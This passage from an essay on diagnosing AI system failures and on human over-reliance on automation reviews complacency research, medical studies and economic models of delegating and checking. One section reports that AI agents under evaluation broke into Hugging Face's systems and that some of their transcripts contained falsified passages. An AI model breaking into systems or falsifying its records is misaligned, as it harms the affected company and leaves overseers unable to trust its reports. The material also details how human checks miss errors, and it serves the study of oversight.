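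How much a model can find also depends on what the organisation recorded. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably traced from the logs provided, because these contain what each agent produced but not what it was given. They collected 220 failures with complete records of both. GPT-4o correctly identified the step where the mistake occurred in 17% of cases from outputs alone, 30% from the full records, and 33% when it could also rerun part of the failed run with a suspected mistake corrected. At the insurer, someone would need to have kept the policyholder's letter and the old prompt. If the insurer overwrites its prompts, the manager can't make the comparison.

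Chen and colleagues also found that early mistakes in Magentic-One were much harder to trace. Accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. They suggest that an early mistake may become visible only after later steps have failed. The insurer's error was also an early one, since it occurred in the first step.

### Several defensible causes

The low scores may partly reflect how researchers ask the question. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) had three experts independently review 289 logs and mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure, which took 346 hours of expert time. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it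 was fine to start by writing code.

In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that earlier benchmarks marked sensible answers as wrong. They had models analyse each log several times, and the resulting rankings of steps matched the experts' rankings far better than chance. Their conclusion fits the SNAFUcatchers finding that failures came from several weaknesses combining. But a manager who gets a ranked list of causes still has to decide what to change, and probably has to test more than one of them.

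Experts who agree about what happened can still disagree about which step was responsible. Under the rule Chen and colleagues use, unlike the one Zhang and colleagues use, a failure belongs to a later part of the system if that part was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. The insurer's automated check never receives the letter, so intake is responsible under both rules. If the insurer had set up the check to compare each record with the letter, and it had missed the same error, the check would be responsible under Chen and colleagues' rule. Choosing between these answers requires knowing what each part was supposed to do, which the log of a run may not show.

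Labelling takes so much expert time that researchers have started to give some of it to AI. Human experts typically needed 30 to 40 minutes for each of the 1,343 labels in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which probably adds up to between 670 and 900 hours. For *ReCast* (2026), three AI models labelled 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 and two agreed on another 346, which left 384 for people to review. The people who labelled the failures in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) saw three AI models' suggestions first, because the logs were long and difficult. This saves time, but models can make the same mistakes as each other, and people who have seen a suggestion may look less hard for an alternative. An AI system's score on such a benchmark then partly measures its agreement with other AI systems.

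Half an hour per failure is much less than the six hours in the invented calculation. But these experts had the log, already knew the run had failed, and didn't have to reproduce or repair anything. An AI tool that identifies the right step half the time could shorten the search, though somebody would still have to check its answer.

Suppose such tools become good enough to bring R down to one hour. Working out causes afresh would then take the insurer two hours a week, less than the 2.5 hours it takes to keep a mental model of a system that changes only twice a year. Unless the tools also made the system much easier to learn, keeping a mental model of even a slow-changing system would take more time than it saved, and fewer people would be able to tell whether the tools' explanations were right.

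### An inquiry with too much to read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows the work outsiders had to do to reconstruct events on this scale. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

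The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Three people would have needed 27 working days to read the transcripts once at half an hour each, roughly the rate for the benchmark logs, and these transcripts were extremely long. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents", using about $400,000 worth of AI processing that OpenAI provided free.

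The investigators had planned one two-day visit to gather the records, but they needed three visits. They returned once to clarify how OpenAI had put the data together and again to get a more complete set of transcripts. Even then, a small part of the agents' activity was missing. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained passages that the agents had falsified, although only on a small scale.

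The investigators first thought that a name used throughout the messages meant a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. Someone who had followed the messages from the start might have known this. METR gave what it called preliminary answers to seven questions and left others open, including why so many agents stopped at the same time on 12 July. OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation during the visits, and METR's work did not include checking the company's account.

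This was an extreme case, and few organisations will run 1,200 agents that behave like this. But the investigators also had advantages that the insurer's claims manager would lack. They were specialists, the company cooperated, and they had far more computing power than most firms would use to investigate a complaint.

### Why the cost comes back

OpenAI and METR both had to study the same incident, and a third party who wanted to check either account would also need to go back to the records. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific papers. An author works out once how a paper's claims depend on evidence and assumptions, then writes prose that leaves out much of this structure. Every reviewer or reader who wants to check the paper has to reconstruct it. Ma argues that because each of them does this work separately,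 a small reduction in the effort of checking helps them all.

The claims manager, an auditor, a regulator and the policyholder's lawyer may also all want to know why the system refused the burst-pipe claim. If each starts from the refusal letter and takes the six hours assumed in this example, they spend 24 hours in total on the same question. Some of this repetition is useful, because an auditor who simply accepts the manager's explanation hasn't checked anything. But the auditor could check it much faster with the letter, both prompts and the results of the test runs.

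Different companies may also work out the same causes separately. When engineers presented their incidents at the STELLA workshop, listeners from the other firms said things like "that has happened here". Some of those firms had perhaps already put work into finding much the same weakness in their own systems.

Ma proposes that scientists publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, listing its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and showing how they support or contradict each other. A reader could then check one link without reconstructing the whole argument. Making a blueprint takes extra work from the author, who has to judge how to divide up the argument. Only a prototype exists so far, so it isn't clear how much checking time blueprints would save.

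Even a clear record of a cause can go out of date when the system changes. Suppose the manager writes down that the shortened intake prompt makes the model pick the earliest event in a letter. That note is useful until someone rewrites the prompt or replaces the model, perhaps two weeks later. After that, nobody knows whether it is still true, and the next person with a similar complaint has to start again.

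The manager could instead keep the policyholder's letter as a test, with the correct record and decision, and have staff run it several times whenever anyone changes a prompt or a model. The correct answer depends on the letter and the policy, not on how the intake step works, so the test stays valid after most changes to the system. If the test takes two hours to set up and would save a six-hour reconstruction, it is worth having when the fault has more than a one-in-three chance of coming back. However, it covers only mistakes that show up in this letter. If the system fails the test in June, the manager will know the fault is back, but somebody will still have to find out why.

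## First view: over-trust is a failure of attention

The insurer can use the policyholder's letter as a test only because she complained. None of its staff had noticed anything wrong with the refusal. Human-factors researchers developed an explanation for such misses mainly by studying pilots and industrial plant operators. People are bad at watching for rare faults, and when a machine is nearly always right, they keep checking it and finding nothing, so they gradually check less, usually without deciding to.

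Researchers call it automation complacency when someone monitors an automated system less closely than its fault rate calls for. Automation bias is the related habit of relying on a machine's recommendation, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mostly about process plants, set out much of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She thought designers often automate because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

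People are bad at monitoring automatic systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where little happened. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody must then notice when the alarm stops working, and operators won't watch an alarm closely either if it has worked for years. A classic way to force operators to pay attention was to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

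An attentive operator may still be unable to judge what the computer is doing. It can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it isn't clear why the operator should overrule it when they disagree with its decision.

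Taking over, by contrast, is difficult because operators lack practice. An experienced operator may lose their skill after years of monitoring, and a failing plant is likely to need unusual handling. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine doesn't get that time. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The insurer could face the same problem. Staff who handled claims before the system arrived know what an ordinary burst-pipe letter looks like, but a person hired next year may only see the claims that the automated check flags.

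Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for a leak or a blockage holds the readings steady, so nothing looks wrong until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely intervene. Companies probably also find the expense hardest to justify for those systems.

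### Four dials and a green light

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own for the paper. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. A report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to contain an early account of one of them, with 24 adults, and gives the design in detail.

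Each person had to keep a target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervise a program that monitored four dials, all at the same time. When a pointer drifted, the program normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told everyone that the program wasn't completely reliable, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

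There were 16 faults in every ten minutes. For half the participants, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for some and nine for the others. For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had an average of 4.5 faults to find for themselves every ten minutes while the program was running.

The people with the alternating program were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the people with the constant program caught far fewer. In the 1993 paper, this difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. The 1992 experiment ended with the program switched off for 20 minutes. The people who had used the constant program then improved, but they didn't reach the level of the others.

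More surprisingly, whether a constant program missed two faults or seven made no significant difference to the people using it, though one would expect a program that misses nearly half the faults to keep anybody alert. The researchers took their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who thought that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that repeated similar encounters reinforce that view. But the experiment had only about six people at each constant level, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

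When watching the dials was the only task, people caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency appeared in these experiments when other work competed for people's attention, which suggests that boredom alone didn't cause it. Almost anyone who checks AI outputs as one part of a job would have other work competing for their attention too.

Ordinary learning could be enough to produce complacency, without any special flaw in the mind. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of an operator, based on a simple network that learns from experience. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of varying the automation's reliability and of periodically handing control back to the operator. Other models might fit the same results.

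### Errors of omission and commission

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of error people make when using automated aids that recommend what to do. In errors of omission, people miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out. In errors of commission, they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and made recommendations. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it monitored the instruments better. People with the computer missed events it hadn't flagged, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

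At the insurer, an employee who opens only the claims that the automated check flags would make an error of omission on the burst-pipe claim. If the manager asked an employee to approve the refusal, and they did so with the original letter on the screen, they would make an error of commission.

Inattention explains omissions well, but commissions are harder to explain this way because the person has usually looked at something before agreeing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow incorrect automated advice either because they overlook signs of an error or because they consider the system's judgement better than their own. Only the first is a failure of attention. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to explain complacency and bias together. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal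 Caution* (2026) reports that they drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained both as problems in how people allocate attention. On this account, a person can look at a reading that contradicts the system and still not take it in.

### What training and experience change

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and automation bias in both teams and individuals. Simple practice didn't remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Letting people experience the automation failing during training helped more than just warning them that it could fail.

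Experience does help in some cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

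| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Ten correct answers in a row had apparently been enough to make them rely on a product that was then wrong 30% of the time.

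Other experts have been much more resistant. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25% because the AI contradicted it. In another 29, the AI led them to correct a mistake. The 7% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, since the 560 include cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert. These experts had also given their own answer before they saw the advice, unlike people who accept outputs by default.

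*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task that matched their real work, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. Some of the apparent inattention in these experiments may therefore be indifference, because a person who earns a small fee per task has little reason to check the AI's output, however well they can concentrate.

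### Physicians and wrong advice from ChatGPT

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, physicians did a task close to their own work, with advice from a language model. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) set out the protocol before the trial began. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

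The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% consulted ChatGPT. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got its recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

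Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given only unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These figures seem to average all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

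The preprint attributes this to automation bias, but the design doesn't quite establish that. Both groups had advice from ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. A physician who recognised a wrong recommendation and relied on their own judgement would still have lacked the correct advice the other group received. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the absence of good advice rather than misplaced trust. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that they weren't enough.

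The mammogram figures have the same gap, since they also compare right suggestions with wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* gives firmer support because it includes a baseline. In a simulated diagnosis task, incorrect AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below their baseline. Losing good advice can't explain that drop, so the bad advice itself must have done some harm.

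*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians with AI training used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw ratings of the recommendations' likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide margin of error (1.4 to 13.9). This fits the attention view, because physicians could see from the ratings which recommendations to look at more closely.

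It isn't clear how much of automation bias is specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. If people follow a colleague's bad advice about as readily as a computer's, part of automation bias may just be a general tendency to accept advice.

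### What 319 knowledge workers reported

Most studies of office workers rely on self-reports. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used generative AI. (This is a different Lee from the co-author of Lee and See's review.) O'Brien and colleagues, who adapted some of the survey's questions for their own study of researchers, report that workers with more confidence in the tool described doing less critical evaluation of its output, while those with more confidence in themselves described doing more. The workers also said their effort had shifted from producing material to verifying and integrating the tool's output. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* adds that time pressure and a lack of subject knowledge were both associated with greater reliance.

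All of this rests on people's judgements of their own thinking, which are an especially weak guide to inattention because someone who has stopped looking closely may not have noticed that they stopped. The association between confidence and checking also doesn't show that confidence causes people to check less. Workers may be confident in the tool on tasks where it has done well, and reasonably check those less.

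### Why fluent mistakes are hard to notice

People who do a job carelessly usually leave signs of it in what they write, and readers learn to use those signs. If a junior claims handler skims a policyholder's letter, their note might contain a wrong date, a blank field or a phrase like "some sort of leak", and any of these could make a colleague go back to the letter.

Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, but a language model's errors mostly look like correct output. The insurer's mistaken refusal reads just like a correct one. It lacks the usual signs that prompt a second look, so a reader who relies on those signs will pass it as easily as a correct refusal.

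Giving reasons for an AI's answer may make over-trust worse. In a 2021 study described in Communications of the ACM, researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft found that adding explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told the magazine that such explanations often create "an illusion of understanding". The reasons in the refusal letter could have this effect on a busy reader, who sees that the decision follows from them but doesn't ask whether they fit the claim.

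This seems plausible, but researchers have asserted it more often than tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. The physician trial didn't test this either, since both groups read fluent recommendations. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice in polished and in clumsy wording, and count how many accepted each version. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because people also missed the faults behind the green light on the 1992 simulator, which involved no prose.

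### Is "complacency" only a name for the miss?

Some safety researchers think complacency is an empty concept. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that it renames the outcome it is supposed to explain. Investigators say that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent, but their evidence that he was complacent is that he missed the warning. NASA's manual for coding aviation incidents, quoted in the 1992 report, shows how easily this happens. It defined complacency partly by "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", which an investigator could hardly observe after the event.

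Defenders can reply that inattention is more than a label for the effect, because experimenters can produce the effect and remove it. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted from how the program behaved who would miss more faults, and the effect disappeared when they took the other tasks away. This reply is good but incomplete, because the 1992 experiment recorded whether people caught the faults, not where they looked, so the researchers still had to infer the lapse in attention from the missed faults. Measuring where people looked separately, with eye-tracking or a log of which readings they opened, would avoid this circular reasoning. An insurer could similarly record whether staff opened a claimant's letter before they approved a decision.

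Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more precise objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Nobody can look at everything all the time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults. A miss is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than the best strategy required. Otherwise, they wrote in a passage quoted by Aerossurance's *Complacency*, calling the behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

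In the simulator, a fault on the dials lasted ten seconds. Someone who glances at the dials every t seconds, where t is at least ten, has about a 10/t chance of catching a fault, so a person who looks every 25 seconds catches about 40% of them. Whether that is often enough depends on how much a missed fault matters compared with a drifting target or a low fuel tank. The researchers had not specified this, and had told people to focus on the other tasks.

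However, the people with the alternating program caught many more faults, and the groups did not differ significantly on the joystick and fuel tasks. Those with the constant program could apparently have looked more often without doing much worse on the other tasks. With 12 people in each group, a modest drop in performance might have gone undetected, and the measures wouldn't have shown extra effort or fatigue.

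*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to different ways of dividing attention in a simulation of this kind. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had more costly monitoring strategies. This supports the charge of complacency, but only if the modellers chose the right costs. In real work, those costs depend on what errors and checks are worth to the organisation, which is an economic question that measuring attention cannot settle.

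### What inattention leaves unexplained

The attention view is strongest when someone whose job is to watch the system stops doing it well. At the insurer, nobody had that job. Most of the 10,000 outputs a day go unread because the company arranged for staff to see only flagged claims, and whoever approved that arrangement may have been paying full attention at the time.

Lapses of attention should also vary between people. If two reviewers each missed 60% of errors independently, they would both miss only 36%, so several reviewers would catch much of what any one of them missed. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that teams are vulnerable too suggests that people's lapses aren't independent, perhaps because colleagues share software and deadlines, or because each expects another to check. If so, the explanation is partly about the organisation.

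This view also doesn't easily explain people who know about the bias and still don't check. Warnings don't cure a limit on attention, just as knowing about an optical illusion doesn't make it go away, but someone who knows about the limit can plan around it, for example by setting up alarms or by regularly doing some of the work by hand, as Bainbridge suggested 43 years ago. Many people who know they aren't checking do neither. Simon Willison, for instance, knew that he was accepting features unreviewed. A claims manager could likewise have read all the research on complacency and still decide that 42 full-time reviewers would cost too much.

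## Second view: default trust is a rational response to costly checking

On the economic view, people check an output when they expect the check to save more than it costs, and otherwise they accept the output. They can do this without being inattentive or biased towards machines. A manager who turns down 42 reviewers may simply have made this calculation. Moray and Inagaki were already close to this view when they objected to calling every miss complacent.

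Suppose an employee costs the insurer £30 an hour, so the ten minutes it takes to compare a letter with its decision cost £5. One decision in 100 is wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each one caught saves the insurer £500 on average. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × £500 = £4. Checking all 2,000 claims would cost £10,000 a day and save £8,000, so the insurer is better off not checking them.

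The same calculation can favour checking some claims. If 5% of refusals for gradual leaks are wrong, checking each one saves £20 on average, so the insurer should check them all. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. The £500 is the insurer's loss, but a family with a flooded kitchen may lose far more. If the average loss to everyone is £5,000, checking an ordinary claim saves £40 on average, and hiring the 42 reviewers would be worth it.

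People's own accounts partly fit this view. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, as the economic view predicts. Others checked when an answer seemed strange, which takes little effort but can miss fluently written mistakes.

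People can also avoid checking by not using the AI. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of sustained use of language models, used the tool less even for tasks it could in principle do. It saved them time only if prompting, checking and repairing together took less work than their old method.

### A model of delegating and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. The worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1:

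- d is the probability of delegating a task to the AI.
- s is the effort spent checking each delegated output.

If the AI has made an error, the worker finds it with probability φ(s), where s is the worker's effort. This detection function is zero with no effort and rises as effort increases, but by less and less. In the main example, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's detection skill. At full effort (s = 1), a worker with a skill of 0.1 finds 17% of the AI's errors, and one with a skill of 1.0 finds 67%.

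A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. If the worker gets a task right with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a, the overall chance of success is

p = (1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

The last term covers tasks that the AI gets wrong and the worker then corrects. Doing a task by hand costs the worker C_w in effort, and checking costs C_v(s). If using the AI itself costs nothing, the worker's expected cost is

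cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w].

The worker gains b_W from a success and loses ℓ_W from a failure. The institution that employs them has its own stakes, b_I and ℓ_I, and bears only a fraction ξ of the worker's cost. Their utilities, which measure how well each does overall, are

U_W = b_W p − ℓ_W(1 − p) − cost

U_I = b_I p − ℓ_I(1 − p) − ξ cost.

The worker chooses d and s to maximise U_W, and the institution bears the consequences. In this model, checking never leads the worker to reject a correct output, which makes checking look somewhat better than it is.

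### A worked example

Huang and colleagues' default values are p_w = 0.75, p_a = 0.65, b_W = 8, ℓ_W = 6, b_I = 14, ℓ_I = 12 and ξ = 0.3, with C_v(s) = s. They chose these values to make the effects easy to see, not to describe a real workplace. Suppose also that doing a task by hand costs the worker C_w = 2.5.

If the worker works by hand, the worker gets 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 and the institution gets 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75. If the worker delegates everything without checking it, the worker gets 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 and the institution gets 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9.

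Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the worker's skill. When the worker finds an error and redoes the task, they have a 0.75 chance of turning a failure into a success. Success instead of failure is worth 14 to them, because they gain 8 and avoid losing 6. The expected gain is therefore 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, or 8 after subtracting 2.5 for redoing the task. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so finding every error would be worth K = 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task.

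The first bit of checking finds errors at a rate of 2α per unit of effort, where α is the worker's skill, so it returns 2.8 × 2α = 5.6α per unit. Each unit of effort costs 1, so checking is worthwhile only when α is above about 0.18. A worker with a skill of 0.1 would get a return of only 0.56 and does best not to check at all.

A more skilled worker keeps checking until the return on extra effort falls to 1, which happens at s = √(K/2α) − 1/(2α). At a skill of 1.0, s is about 0.68, which is enough to find 58% of the AI's errors.

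| | Works by hand | Delegates, skill 0.1 | Delegates, skill 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best checking effort | none needed | 0 | 0.68 |
| Chance of success | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Worker's utility | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Institution's utility | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

The less skilled worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is and reasons correctly, yet more tasks fail and the institution loses 1.85 per task. Workers with a skill between about 0.18 and 0.37 do check the AI's output, but so little or so ineffectively that the institution would still be better off if they worked by hand.

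### Why the best choice jumps

For a given checking effort, each task a worker delegates changes their utility by the same amount, so they should delegate everything if that amount is positive and nothing if it is negative. A small change in circumstances can switch a worker from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it, with or without checks.

Checking is never worthwhile for workers with a skill of 0.1. Delegating saves them the effort C_w but lowers their chance of success by 0.1, an expected loss of 14 × 0.1 = 1.4. A worker with C_w = 1.39 should therefore do every task by hand, while one with C_w = 1.41 should delegate every task unchecked. The second worker gains 0.01 per task by delegating, and the institution loses about 2.2.

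In the main example, checking effort itself rises smoothly from zero once a worker's skill passes the threshold. Huang and colleagues found that it can jump too if the first bit of checking achieves very little. A jump seems likely at the insurer, where a reviewer who only glanced at the mistaken refusal would find nothing wrong and would have to open the policyholder's letter to see the mistake. Real workers probably change their habits less abruptly. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises faster as people delegate more, some workers delegated only part of their work.

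Because of these jumps, a more accurate AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose working by hand takes an employee 1.0 units of effort, and their detection skill is 0.1. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, the employee does the task themselves and the institution's payoff is 7.2. If the institution buys an AI that is right 70% of the time, the employee delegates the task without checking the output, and the payoff falls to 6.2.

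Training can have a similar effect. If an employee with the same costs improves their detection skill from 0.35 to 0.36, they switch from working by hand to delegating with checks, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to about 7.05. But much more training would help the institution.

### What happens when experimenters change the costs

An economic explanation is hard to test if researchers can explain any failure to check by supposing a hidden cost. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, avoided this problem by varying the costs and rewards directly. In five studies, 731 online workers solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested one of four exits. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the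 share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

Some people saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether people saw a highlighted path | 340 | Without the path, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. The path clearly reduced it only in large mazes |
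| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, half of them from the first study | The highlighted path led to less overreliance in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the explanation made a mistake | 286, of whom 31 were new | Overreliance was lowest when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
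| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighting than for written directions |

This is good evidence that the effort of checking affects whether people do it. Solving a large maze alone takes a lot of effort and following a highlighted path takes much less, so the path makes checking worthwhile. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same route, but people have to trace it themselves, and these directions did no better than no explanation.

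Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to reduce overreliance in medium mazes too, but they found no clear difference. They suggest that these mazes weren't hard enough. In the third study, nobody who saw the blue path accepted a wrong suggestion, but that group had only 15 people.

The bonus study doesn't rule out the attention view, because a larger reward may also make people concentrate harder. The flight simulator experiments don't fit the economic view well, since people with a less reliable program didn't clearly monitor it more closely, though the groups were small.

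Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because the reader can see the walls on the screen and knows that a path crossing one is wrong. Someone reading the insurer's refusal letter has no similar way to check its reasons.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI-generated answers with the source document alone or with additional help. Adding an explanation written by a language model made them rely on the answers more, and they missed errors when the explanation also recommended a decision. Such explanations are quick to read but don't necessarily make the answers easier to check.

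### Paying people to decide for themselves

A more recent experiment tested whether employers could change reliance by paying for independent work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, first derived a rule for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer. The person does so if the AI's chance of being right is at least

P_H − λ/(γ + β),

where P_H is the person's own chance of being right, λ the effort of solving the problem, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. (This β is unrelated to anything in Huang and colleagues' example.) The person gives up some accuracy to save effort, and gives up less when the stakes are higher.

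With the figures from the worked example, the rule gives a threshold of 0.75 − 2.5/14, or about 0.57. A worker who is right 75% of the time and can't check the AI's answers should accept them if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, even if the worker doesn't think the AI is better than they are.

Holstein and colleagues then asked 180 people to identify distorted images with an AI's advice. They included images on which people usually did better than the AI, images on which they did worse, and images on which the two did about equally well. Everyone could see roughly how confident the AI was, and the most anyone could earn was the same in each of three groups:

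- In the standard group, a correct answer earned 6p however the person reached it.
- In the flat-bonus group, a correct answer earned 3p, with another 3p if the person had solved it independently.
- In the targeted-bonus group, a correct answer earned 3p, with another 6p for solving it independently, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

The incentives reduced overreliance, and the targeted bonus also improved the combined performance of people and AI. The flat bonus encouraged people to sacrifice performance, because it paid them to work alone even on images where the AI was better. These results support the claim that pay affects reliance, though identifying pictures for a few pence is very different from working in insurance.

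Evidence from professional work is much more limited. Huang and colleagues applied their model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, counting a reading as correct only if it matched experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. From these scores they inferred that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, but the three scores differ by only one to three cases.

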